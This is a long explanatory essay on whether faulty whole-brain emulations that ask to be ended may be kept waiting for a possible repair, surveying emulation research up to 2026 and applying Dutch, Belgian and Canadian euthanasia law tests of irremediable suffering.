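# Irremediable suffering in brain emulations whose faults might later be repaired

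## Faulty brain emulations that ask to be ended

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave, and perhaps feel, as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss the possibility partly because early attempts could go wrong in a way that medicine has never had to deal with. A mistake in the scan or the software might leave an emulated person in unbearable distress, and that person might ask to be ended. The makers might reply that they can't correct the mistake yet but expect to find and fix it later. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how bad the suffering is, how likely the correction is, how long it will take, and who has to live through the wait.

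### How to make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations, following a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which would write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

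The sentence "I am in agony" would be poor evidence of agony if it came from the diary model, which only produces plausible sentences. It would be better evidence if it came from an emulation, because its cause would be a working copy of whatever produces such sentences in a person who is in agony.

In the most likely route to a brain emulation, researchers record as much of the subject's brain activity as they can while the subject is alive. After death, they fix the tissue chemically to preserve its fine structure, remove the brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

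To turn a connectome into a running model, modellers give every neuron equations for how it charges and fires, and every synapse (the junction between two neurons) a strength. They adjust these until the model's activity matches the recordings, then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and act.

Slicing destroys the brain, so the procedure is equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, as Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* put it after an interview with Sandberg. Nobody can go back to the living brain afterwards to measure what fixation and slicing lost.

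### The state of the research in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but simulations of it are still incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues describe OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011 that has produced a crawling simulated worm, and BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that adds simple sensory responses and the animal's zigzag gait. Learning is still on OpenWorm's to-do list. Randi and colleagues found part of the difficulty when they stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring could therefore leave out something needed to run it.

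Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons and some 50 million synapses, based on the connectome. Its one adjustable number set how strongly a synapse affects the next neuron. They chose that number using the feeding circuit, and the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which is impressive for one free parameter. But the model's neurons fired only when stimulated, and Shiu's team left out nearly all neuromodulation, the slower signalling by which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits behave.

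In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, ran a model of 139,255 fly neurons in a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections with use. In September Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of a male fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons. Within days developers were using the map to play the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026).

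Researchers have only partial maps and models of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A team at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle has modelled a column of the same region using some 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones to avoid artefacts at the edge. The team inferred the connections from several kinds of data, without a complete map of any one mouse. It is debatable whether any of this counts as emulation. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored the existing models of all species on ten dimensions, none did well on all ten.

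The mouse lags partly because of cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The proofreading figure may already be far too high. Automated tracing has improved so much that, for volumes of about a cubic millimetre, proofreading now costs roughly as much as imaging.

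The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest sample of it imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. The data filled 1,400 terabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample, and experts had fully checked 104 of them by the original release, spending over three and a half hours on each. Checking the whole brain at that rate would take about 150 million working years, so nobody will do it that way. Imaging one human brain within a decade would also need around 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

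Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They didn't have the wiring of any person's brain, so they filled in the connections statistically from MRI and other scans. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on a new initiative that plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. By the definition above, a model that only learned to predict such data would be a simulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a true human emulation a few decades away.

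### Why the first human ones could be impaired

If someone does succeed in emulating a brain, there are fairly specific reasons to expect problems with the first emulations, most of which follow from the state of the research.

Some faults would start in the scan. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite the map of a fly larva's brain, where manual checks suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. Such errors may add up even if they are rare relative to the volume scanned. If synapses hold memories, as neuroscientists generally think, missing ones would erase or distort memories, and the emulation would wake with something like retrograde amnesia. Linssen and Koene add that running the tracing software for longer catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, so the makers eventually have to stop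 and accept the errors that remain.

A more basic gap is that a map of structure leaves out much about function. Electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, and these help determine how the cell behaves. In a worm or a fly, modellers can make up for this by fitting the model to recordings. In a person they mostly can't, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain at the level of single neurons will never be feasible. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer millions of settings from structure, with no complete record of the living brain to check them against. Neuromodulation is especially worrying because serotonin and dopamine have a lot to do with mood. A human emulation that treated them as crudely as the 2024 fly model did would be unlikely to have a tolerable inner life.

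Faults can also come from the way the computer runs the model. A digital computer advances the model in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene note that if the steps are too large, neurons start to fire in sync when they shouldn't. In a biological brain, excessive synchrony is a feature of epileptic seizures. This false synchrony in the model fades as the steps get smaller, but halving them typically doubles the computation, so there will be pressure to use larger ones. The body and surroundings, which somebody has to build for an emulation, can be faulty too. A brain needs both to make sense of its inputs, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer* points out in reporting a 2013 talk by Sandberg.

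Zanichelli and colleagues recommend emulating worms, fish, flies and mice before humans, so that researchers can remove most of these faults along the way. This should help a lot with faults that show up in behaviour. It should help less with faults that mainly affect how things feel, since a mouse emulation might forage and groom correctly and still be miserable. The first clear report of such a fault may therefore come from a person who has it. Sandberg told Live Science that we may only start to get useful evidence about suffering in software from a human emulation, because that is the first one we can ask.

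There may also be several such people, because makers who cannot calculate the right settings in advance will have to try different ones and compare the results. The Carboncopies foundation, which promotes research on emulation, lists the ethics of discarding imperfect versions during this selection among the field's key issues.

### Sandberg's patients

Sandberg (2014) gives the best-known statement of the problem in *Ethics of brain emulations*. Because there may be no way to prove whether software can suffer, Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For animal emulations, this mostly means treating them kindly, such as by giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. For human emulations, it has an awkward consequence, which BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes at length. If it is wrong to pull the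 plug on a damaged human being, it is also wrong to do so to an emulation with the same damage. We might then accumulate many emulation "patients" without "any realistic chance of a 'cure'", which would use significant resources and contribute nothing to improving the technology.

In the interview with Live Science, Sandberg called them brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of", and left open whether scientists could store them and try to make a better version. In the 2013 talk, Sandberg had said that some emulations might have rights but "existences not worth experiencing", and asked when we should end them, or whether we would store them indefinitely.

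The argument is that if we may not end the human's life, we may not end the emulation either. But several countries allow doctors, under conditions, to end a patient's life at the patient's request, and there the same reasoning would permit ending the emulation too. Sandberg's patients are a problem because we have to keep them going whatever they want, but a patient who asks to stop is in a different position. Linssen and Koene briefly mention that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which would be "akin to euthanasia". They add only that operators may have different moral views and that regulations may restrict the options.

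One might also question Sandberg's assumption that the damage cannot realistically be undone. With software, this is hard to be sure of, because the makers may still have the scan, can inspect every variable in the model, and will probably have better methods next year. That is good for the patient if a cure comes soon, but if it doesn't, the makers could keep saying for a very long time that they might eventually be able to fix the fault.

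### The request and the possible repair

The hard case involves a request, a fault and a possible repair. The request is the emulation's present wish to be ended permanently. The fault is a defect in the scan, the model, its settings or its simulated body, which the makers understand as a problem of software or data. The repair is a change that would remove or ease the fault but does not exist yet. It has to reach the instance that is suffering, where an instance is one running copy with its own experiences from the moment it starts. The "better version" that Sandberg mentioned would be a replacement, a new emulation of the same brain, started afresh. That might be a good outcome for the makers and the original person's family, but it would not help the emulation that asked to be ended.

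Some hospital patients also ask to die when they could in principle wait for a new drug. Patients age and often get sicker while they wait, whereas an emulation has no tissue to wear out (although Linssen and Koene warn that running one for long at too low a fidelity could damage it). Its makers can save its full state and pause it, so that it need not suffer during the years until a repair. They could even copy it and test a repair on one instance while another waits, but then there would be two that can suffer.

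Asking the question this way means assuming that the emulation is conscious and that its request is competent, voluntary and settled. With a real emulation, people would dispute every one of these assumptions. There is no agreement on which capacities would give an emulation moral status, or on how to test for them. If the emulation is not conscious, ending it is no worse than closing any other program.

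The assumption that the request is competent, voluntary and settled may be the more fragile of the two. A competent person understands what they are asking for and can reason about it, but here the fault that causes the misery is in the same brain that does the reasoning, and it might produce the hopelessness directly. A voluntary request is free of pressure, which is hard to establish when the people who receive it also control the emulation's surroundings and settings. Linssen and Koene expect personality, desires and goals to shift after an upload even when all goes well, so an observer would have trouble telling a settled wish from the shock of being uploaded. If all three conditions are granted, the main remaining reason to refuse is that the fault might be repaired. Euthanasia law has tests for whether the suffering is irremediable and whether there is any reasonable alternative to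 death, and both bear on that possibility.

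## How euthanasia law decides that suffering has no remedy

No euthanasia law covers software, so anyone who applies one to an emulation is arguing by analogy. In the Netherlands, for instance, only a doctor may end a life on request, and the patient must be at least twelve years old. It is unclear whether an emulation started last week from the scan of a sixty-year-old meets that age requirement. The analogy is still useful because the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada let doctors help some patients to die who might otherwise live for decades. Legislators and doctors there have had to decide what it means for suffering to have no remedy, and their answers differ somewhat.

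### The Dutch tests

Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 the law has exempted doctors who meet six requirements of due care and report the death. Five regional review committees (RTE, from their Dutch initials) check every report. The RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (January 2026) explains how the committees interpret the requirements. They plan to update the code twice a year, and the English summary on their website, *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, lists the January version as the latest.

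Two of the six requirements concern remedies. The doctor must be convinced that the suffering is unbearable and *uitzichtloos* (literally "without outlook"), which the committees' English texts translate as "no prospect of improvement". The doctor and patient must also conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative.

The RTE define suffering as having no prospect of improvement if doctors can neither cure the condition that causes it nor ease the symptoms enough to make them bearable. A patient with an incurable disease does not meet this test if drugs keep the symptoms tolerable. The doctor starts from the diagnosis and prognosis and looks for a realistic way, other than death, to remove or ease the symptoms. The doctor must consider how much a treatment would help and how hard it would be on the patient.

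The requirement about alternatives exists because euthanasia is drastic and irreversible. If there is a less drastic way to end the suffering or reduce it substantially, the committees want doctors to prefer it, and it need not be a medical treatment. They count an alternative as reasonable if it passes a three-part test:

1. It substantially reduces the patient's unbearable suffering.
2. It takes effect within a reasonable period.
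3. It has an acceptable balance of benefit and burden.

A treatment is a reasonable alternative to euthanasia only if the relief it brings lasts for some time. A drastic or lengthy intervention with a limited result generally doesn't qualify. In judging the burden of a treatment, the doctor considers how many treatments the patient has already had, the side effects, the stage of the illness, and the patient's age and stamina. Patients don't have to try every conceivable treatment, but turning down a reasonable alternative can block the request.

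When the RTE review a case, they ask whether the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that the suffering was hopeless and that no reasonable alternative existed. This standard does not require proof that a remedy is impossible. The committees find nothing to question in about 95% of reports. They expect much more caution when the suffering comes wholly or partly from a psychiatric disorder. The doctor must then consult an independent psychiatrist, who gives an opinion on the diagnosis, whether the request is voluntary and well considered, and the prospects and alternatives. An emulation's request would need at least this much scrutiny, since its fault might be affecting both its mood and its judgement.

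### Belgium and Canada

Belgium's Euthanasia Act, also from 2002, resembles the Dutch law but writes more of the test into the statute. It requires the patient to be in a medically hopeless situation, with physical or mental suffering that is constant, unbearable and impossible to relieve. The suffering must come from a serious and incurable disorder, which may be the result of an illness or an accident. The doctor must discuss any remaining treatment options and palliative care with the patient, and both must agree that there is no other reasonable solution. If the patient is not expected to die soon, the doctor must consult a second colleague, and at least a month must pass between the written request and the death. After the death, the doctor has four working days to send a federal commission its report form, the Federale Controle en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie's *Registratiedocument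 Euthanasie* (2026).

Canada calls the practice medical assistance in dying, or MAID, and its rules are in section 241.2 of the Criminal Code. The patient must have a "grievous and irremediable medical condition", which the section defines by three criteria. The patient must meet all of them:

- The patient has "a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability".
- The patient is in "an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability".
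- The illness, disease, disability or decline causes enduring physical or psychological suffering that is intolerable to the patient and "cannot be relieved under conditions that they consider acceptable".

The patient must also be able to make their own health decisions, and two independent assessors must confirm that the case meets the requirements (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). If the patient's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, the assessments must normally take at least 90 days, and the assessors must discuss "the reasonable and available means" of relief with the patient and agree that the patient has seriously considered them. An emulation has no natural death to foresee, so these extra safeguards would apply to it.

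Canada excludes people whose only medical condition is a mental illness from assisted dying. Parliament introduced the exclusion in 2021 as a temporary measure and extended it in 2023 and again in 2024, to 17 March 2027, according to Magennis and Carlson (2026) in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*. This year a joint parliamentary committee recommended keeping it indefinitely. Three senators on the committee, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026), disagreed in their *Dissenting Report*. They criticised the committee's process and the quality of its evidence, and urged the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

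The government followed the majority and on 27 October introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the expiry date. In November MPs voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the justice committee, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). After the committee's study, the bill would still need a final vote in the Commons and Senate approval.

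Aiello notes that it can be very hard to tell whether a mental illness is irremediable. The Dutch committees handle this uncertainty case by case, with an extra expert and great caution, while Canada excludes the whole category. If a doubtful prognosis justifies that exclusion, it is also an argument for excluding emulations, at least at first. Psychiatrists have treated many people with severe depression, but the makers of the first emulation in agony would have no earlier cases to learn from.

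### Whose judgement counts

Euthanasia laws use two standards for deciding that suffering is irremediable. Suffering meets the objective standard if no treatment would work, and the subjective standard if no treatment acceptable to the patient would work.

The Dutch test of hopelessness is mostly objective. The RTE write in their English summary that doctors can determine the absence of prospects "with a reasonable degree of objectivity", whereas unbearableness is "a subjective notion". But the test of hopelessness also takes account of the burden of treatment, which varies from patient to patient. Doctor and patient must conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative, and the patient has a large say in what counts as reasonable. Belgium similarly combines an objective requirement, that the disorder be incurable, with a joint conclusion about alternatives.

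Canada's third criterion gives the most weight to the patient's judgment, since relief counts only if the patient finds its conditions acceptable. The other two criteria use the terms "incurable" and "irreversible", which on their face describe the medical condition regardless of what the patient thinks of the available treatments.

Suppose an emulation is in constant anguish, and its makers can stop the anguish today by turning down all its emotional responses. It would then feel little about anything, including its own children. If a remedy is any intervention that would end the suffering, then this suffering has one. Under Canada's third criterion, the emulation could say that it finds relief on those terms unacceptable. A Dutch doctor would have to discuss with the emulation whether the relief was worth a life without feeling. Some people in agony would accept such a life and others would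 find it worse than death, so it would be odd to decide without asking the emulation.

It is unclear who could make the objective part of the judgement for an emulation. A Dutch doctor who does not know enough to judge the alternatives is supposed to find a colleague who does. The only people who understood an early emulation well enough might be its makers. They would have reasons to be optimistic about repair, such as professional pride and a wish to keep their only working example. The RTE require the second doctor to have no personal, organisational, hierarchical or financial tie to the first, and to have played no part in the patient's recent treatment. An equivalent rule for emulations would require makers to open their models and data to outside modellers before any request arrived, because an outsider could hardly learn such a system in a few weeks. The outside modeller would probably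 have to work with a psychiatrist. The RTE already recognise that one expert may not be enough when a patient has both dementia and a psychiatric disorder.

### Treatments that do not exist yet

None of the three statutes mentions treatments still under development, and their wording suggests that the drafters had existing treatments in mind. Belgian doctors must discuss the treatment options that remain, which can hardly include treatments not yet invented. In Canada, the assessors discuss means of relief that are "reasonable and available". Under the Dutch code, which also refers to the present, suffering is hopeless when there are no treatment options that could make it bearable.

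Reading the laws this way makes practical sense because researchers are looking for treatments for most serious diseases, and some of them will succeed. If the mere possibility of a future discovery made a disease curable, hardly any patient could qualify for euthanasia. Legislators who wrote detailed conditions for it presumably meant some patients to meet them.

But it would be strange to ignore the future completely. Suppose that a regulator is about to approve an effective drug, and that the patient's hospital will have it next month. A doctor who read "available" literally could end the patient's life this week, which would be absurd. The Dutch code leaves some room to consider future treatment, because the RTE ask about a realistic prospect of relief and tell doctors to consider the prognosis, and both concern what will happen.

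The three-part test suggests that a future treatment can count against a request if enough is known about it to apply the test, though this reading goes beyond anything the committees have written. Applying the test requires a rough estimate of how much the treatment would help, how soon, and how much it would burden the patient. Doctors can estimate these things for a drug that has passed its trials, but not for one that researchers only hope to discover.

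For emulations, this test would require the makers to identify a particular repair and explain why it should work on this fault, when it should be ready and what it would do to the emulation. A general expectation of fixing the fault eventually would not be enough. Even a good replacement would fail the first part of the test, because it would leave the suffering instance as it was.

Engineers often fix bugs that they didn't understand at first, so it may seem unfair to hold software to this standard, and the makers should get a proper chance to investigate. But people also abandon software with bugs that they never managed to fix, and a fault in an emulation could be much harder to find than an ordinary bug, because the part that matters was copied from a brain that nobody fully understands, not written by engineers.

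A patient who starts an antidepressant waits for an existing treatment to take effect, which doctors know usually takes some weeks. An emulation would mostly be waiting for someone to discover a repair. The repair itself might take effect almost immediately, for instance if it only meant changing a few numbers in the model. The second part of the Dutch test suits the wait for a drug much better than the wait for a discovery, which has no typical length.

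The test of hopelessness also covers relief of symptoms, and the makers might do better at that. They don't need to understand a fault to dull the pain it causes, much as doctors treat pain without curing its cause. The virtual painkillers that Sandberg's 2014 paper proposed for emulated mice could also relieve an emulated person's pain. If they worked well enough, the suffering would no longer be hopeless in the Dutch sense, even if the fault was permanent. Makers who hope to keep a suffering emulation running should therefore look for symptom relief first.

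### Whether a scanning error is a medical condition

All three laws require the suffering to have a medical cause. The Canadian and Belgian statutes do so in the definitions above, and the Dutch requirement comes from the Supreme Court's 2002 Brongersma judgment. A missed synapse or a badly chosen setting in an emulation is not obviously a medical cause, because an emulation has no tissue and a programmer will probably be the one to find the error.

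The RTE require suffering to have a medical basis in order to separate patients from people who feel that their life is "completed" and want to die without having any disorder that would explain it. The same distinction makes sense for emulations. An emulation that is in constant pain because its makers set the strength of certain synapses wrongly has symptoms and a malfunction in the system that produces its experiences, which competent makers could diagnose. Another emulation might work perfectly but be unable to bear being a copy of someone who has died. That might be terrible for it, but its case is closer to the completed-life cases, and Dutch law would not cover it.

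The Dutch committees also don't require a single serious condition. Several minor ones can together cause unbearable suffering, as when an old person has poor sight, poor hearing, worn joints and trouble with balance. This could matter a lot for emulations, because tracing software makes many small mistakes. It might be impossible to find one error that explains an emulation's suffering, and the emulation should not have to identify one.

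The Belgian wording fits emulations surprisingly well, because it covers disorders caused by accidents. If a surgeon's mistake leaves someone with brain damage and constant pain, the pain clearly has a medical cause. If a mistake in chemically preserving or slicing a brain leaves its emulation in constant pain, the case is fairly similar, except that the damage appears in a model of the brain.

Canada's criteria are harder to apply to emulations. "Disability" could cover most faults, but the person must also be in an advanced state of irreversible decline. An emulation that has been in agony since its first second has not declined compared with its own past, though it has declined enormously compared with the person whose brain the makers scanned. The second comparison seems better, since the emulation remembers being that person and experiences the difference as a loss. Without it, the law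 would favour an emulation whose fault slowly got worse over one that had been equally badly off from the start.

The mental illness exclusion would also raise a problem, because everything an emulation suffers is in one sense mental. Even its body is simulated. But Canadian law distinguishes between a mental illness and a brain disease with mental effects. Aiello reports that the bill to extend the exclusion would also let people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's request an assisted death in advance.

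A fault in an emulation's simulated serotonin system might resemble severe depression in its symptoms and a brain disease in its cause. If the makers could locate the fault, there would be a good case for treating it as a brain disease, but otherwise assessors might see only the despair and call it a mental illness. The exclusion for mental illness would then apply to the emulation whose makers had the least idea how to help it. That seems backwards, although one could reply that nobody should end an emulation before finding out what is wrong with it.

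Some causes of suffering would lie outside the model of the brain. A simulated body that produces constant nausea is a fairly clear counterpart of a physical illness. An emulation might instead be miserable because it lives in an empty white room, in which case its makers should try building it somewhere better to live. Under the Dutch code, this would count as an alternative to euthanasia, because alternatives don't have to be medical.

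### A reasonable period for someone who does not age

The second part of the Dutch test depends on what counts as a reasonable period, and the committees do not give a number. The code requires that the improvement be achievable *op afzienbare termijn*, or within a foreseeable term. The earlier English edition, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022), says "in the short term" instead. The committees probably have not relaxed the rule, because the 2026 code does not include this passage in its list of main changes. The translator may have chosen a stricter phrase. Dutch speakers tend to use *afzienbaar* for things that will happen fairly soon, so the two versions are closer in meaning than they look.

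The difference hardly matters for most patients, but it could decide a case about an emulation. If the makers have a funded plan and good reasons to expect a repair in eight years, the repair is literally foreseeable, but eight years is not the short term. If they have no idea when a repair will come, their plan satisfies neither wording.

The RTE add that the patient's life expectancy plays a role in judging the period. A treatment that takes eight months to work is useless to someone with six months to live, but it may be well worth trying for someone of thirty. An emulation does not age, and with maintenance and backups it might run for centuries, so it is unclear what the clause implies in its case.

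The reasonable period should not be interpreted as growing in proportion to life expectancy, because unbearable suffering does not become bearable just because a long life might follow. A year of treatment is 2% of the remaining life of someone who expects to live another fifty years. If that share were reasonable for everyone, an emulation that could run for a thousand years should be willing to suffer for twenty, and one with no limit on its life should be willing to suffer for any finite time.

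The other interpretation is that a short life expectancy can make a treatment too slow, but not every delay is acceptable just because the patient has long to live. An emulation's long life expectancy would then remove one reason to call a repair too slow, but the wait would still have to be reasonable for someone in its condition. This interpretation fits better with the rest of the code, where the committees write that life expectancy plays no role once a case meets the legal requirements, and that patients who could live for many more years may qualify.

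For psychiatric patients, the RTE want doctors to look especially carefully for remaining treatments if the patient is relatively young and could live for many years. I read this mainly as a rule about how thoroughly the doctor should search, though it could also suggest that young patients should put up with more. My reason is that the committees immediately add that patients need not undergo every conceivable treatment. For an emulation, that would mean an unusually thorough search for repairs, with no obligation to wait indefinitely for the result.

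An emulation's life expectancy also depends partly on other people. If its makers can afford to run it for only two more years, a repair that will take three comes too late unless a donor pays for, say, another century. The proportional interpretation has the strange implication that this donation would also make the emulation's present suffering a weaker reason to end its life.

Finally, someone has to choose whether to measure a wait in calendar time or in subjective time, the time the emulation experiences, which depends on how fast the computer runs it. At the speeds Lu and colleagues reached with their human-sized network, an emulation would experience a one-year wait as three to six days. If later hardware ran it at ten times real time, the same wait would last ten years for the emulation.

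The period is limited because the patient has to live through it, so it is natural to measure it in subjective time. This gives the makers some control over whether the wait is reasonable, since they can slow the emulation down. Doing so would shorten the suffering that the emulation goes through before the repair. But the makers could not honestly quote the short subjective wait while running the emulation at full speed to get more data about the fault.

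## Finding the fault and sorting the possible repairs

How long an emulation would have to wait for a repair depends largely on what is wrong with it. If its simulated stomach makes it feel sick all day, the makers could probably fix that within a week. But if its brain needs something that the scan never recorded, there may be nothing left to measure it from.

Some of an emulation's misery might not come from a fault. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that the human brain is prone to mental disorder, and that an exact model of one must be too. This seems right, though it only shows that an emulation could become mentally ill, as anyone could. An investigator should therefore start with the original person's medical history. If that person was severely depressed for thirty years, a depressed emulation may simply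 be accurate, and psychiatrists will have better ideas than programmers about how to treat it.

### Where the fault might be

A fault can arise before anyone takes an image. To preserve a brain, technicians pump fixative through its blood vessels. If a clot blocks a vessel, or they start too long after the heart stops, some cells will deteriorate before the fixative reaches them. An emulation built from that tissue might have the problems that people have after a stroke or a cardiac arrest, such as confusion, memory loss or sudden crying. The investigator can look in the images for swollen, torn or missing cells and check whether the damage is in regions that would explain the symptoms. An MRI scan from the person's last weeks would help show which damage was already there.

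Well-preserved tissue can still give an incomplete model, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells much better than their chemistry. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found several examples of this in the fly. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, used all the settings from Shiu's 2024 model without retuning them, and tested 15 pathways with known functions. They wrote down the criteria for success before each test, repeated each test on a network with shuffled connections, and found that seven pathways passed.

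One of the failures was easy to explain. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the model it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, an electrical synapse helps connect the two, but the map contains only chemical synapses. When the team added a connection by hand in place of the missing one, the pathway worked.

The smell system was worse. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which the fly uses to learn about smells. In the model, any odour activated 68% of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The software that predicts each neuron's transmitter had also misclassified an inhibitory neuron as excitatory. Correcting this was not enough, and the team got normal activity only by reducing one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

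This fault also affected learning. When the team simulated punishment without the odour, the flies still avoided the odour afterwards. After the adjustment, they avoided it only if the punishment and the odour had come together. A person with a comparable fault in the circuits for fear might come to dread everything, including things that had never hurt them. If the scan missed much of the chemistry of mood, the person might instead feel constant gloom.

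To find such a fault, the investigator would compare each cell type's activity with its normal range. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggested a similar check for animal emulations, saying that a simulation is probably not close if its electrical activity does not look like the real animal's. The normal ranges are much less certain for humans, because researchers can record single neurons only in small parts of patients' brains.

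Other faults arise when software traces the neurons, because it can split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. An axon a millimetre long runs through about 50,000 images, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so even rare mistakes will break many axons. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can correct these errors, notes that missing slices often cause splits. A split could cut a region off from its input and leave the emulation numb or partly blind. A merge could send signals to the wrong place, so that a light touch hurts. Both kinds of error can leave signs in the images, such as an axon that stops abruptly in healthy tissue or a neuron with two cell bodies.

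Missed synapses are harder to spot. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, studied the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. They compared two synapse-detection programs on the same fly, and the two resulting wiring diagrams differed about 80% as much as those of the two most similar flies. That comparison covers one circuit in one fly, and one of the programs is fairly old. Still, an investigator could use the method by building the suspect circuit twice, with different software, and checking whether the symptom appears both times.

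Wrong settings might cause the strangest experiences. Yad and Nabila trained networks based on fly wiring to remember a direction, and most did so to within 2 degrees. When the researchers changed every connection strength by 1%, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks trained with added noise were less fragile but also less precise. In a person, a similar sensitivity in the circuits that keep mood steady could cause violent mood swings. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations could have mental disorders that do not occur in nature, so existing diagnoses may not apply.

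Settings are easy to test. Linssen and Koene note that investigators can rerun a model with a different time step or numerical precision and compare the results. If the distress fades as the steps get shorter, the step length is probably the cause. One wrong value among millions would be much harder to find, partly because different combinations of values can produce the same behaviour.

Investigators should check the simulated body first, because it is the easiest part to swap. Minnick's team put their fly in a simulated body and then switched off the signal that warns of approaching objects. The fly walked into a wall and stayed there, although its leg neurons were about as active as before. Someone judging by its behaviour alone might have looked for a fault in the brain.

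A human emulation with bad input from its body might feel breathless or sick, or as if its limbs belonged to someone else. Khan's Cambridge dissertation (2023) includes disturbed embodiment among the disorders of a person's most basic sense of self. If the makers connect the same brain model to another body and the symptoms stop, the brain model is probably fine. They can check for a bleak environment even more easily, by asking the emulation what it would like them to change.

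Testing cell types one at a time could miss the cause of a fault. Minnick and colleagues silenced 11 types of neuron in the overactive smell system. Ten of them made almost no difference on their own, and the other lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%. Silencing all 11 together lowered it to 3%, although the sum of their separate effects predicted 40%. The human brain has far more cell types, and nobody could test every combination, especially as the emulation in each test might be in agony.

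Knowing how the original person functioned would help a great deal. Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests for comparing an emulation with its original, but most of these measure abilities such as memory and planning, and a very unhappy person can do well on them. The makers should add detailed records of mood and pain, which they have to collect while the original person is alive.

### What the makers could do about it

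Researchers already use some of the possible repairs on animal models, so the table can give each repair a rough status. The last three columns apply the Dutch test of relief, time and burden.

| Repair | Status in late 2026 | Relief | Time | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Exists for animal models | Complete if the setting is the whole fault | Minutes to apply, but perhaps years to find | Low, since the makers can undo it |
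| Block the suffering | Exists for signals from a simulated body; only conceivable for despair | Large for bodily pain, doubtful for despair | Immediate for bodily pain | Low for bodily pain, high if it dulls all feeling |
| Correct the model from stored images | Exists for flies and small samples; better tools in testing; foreseeable for a human brain | Large if the images show the error | Months or years | Moderate, because the settings need readjusting |
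| Scan surviving tissue again | Exists for small samples; only conceivable for a whole human brain | Large if the tissue still holds the missing detail | Months for a small region, many years for a brain | Mainly the wait |
| Learn general rules from other brains | In testing on small animals; only conceivable for human moods | Unknown | Unknown | Possible change of character |

Changing a setting is the best case, and it would pass the test once the makers knew which setting to change. But the change might fix one symptom and cause another. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes a worm model in which tuning reduced the error in forward crawling from 5.8% to 1.9%, but the tuned values did not necessarily suit other behaviours.

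Adjusting the settings can't make up for a bad wiring map either. Yad and Nabila moved a trained network to different versions of the wiring and readjusted about 30 numbers to try to restore its accuracy. When the versions came from the same fly and differed only in how researchers had filtered the connections, this cut the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees. When a different program had detected the synapses, the error fell only from 83 to 61 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

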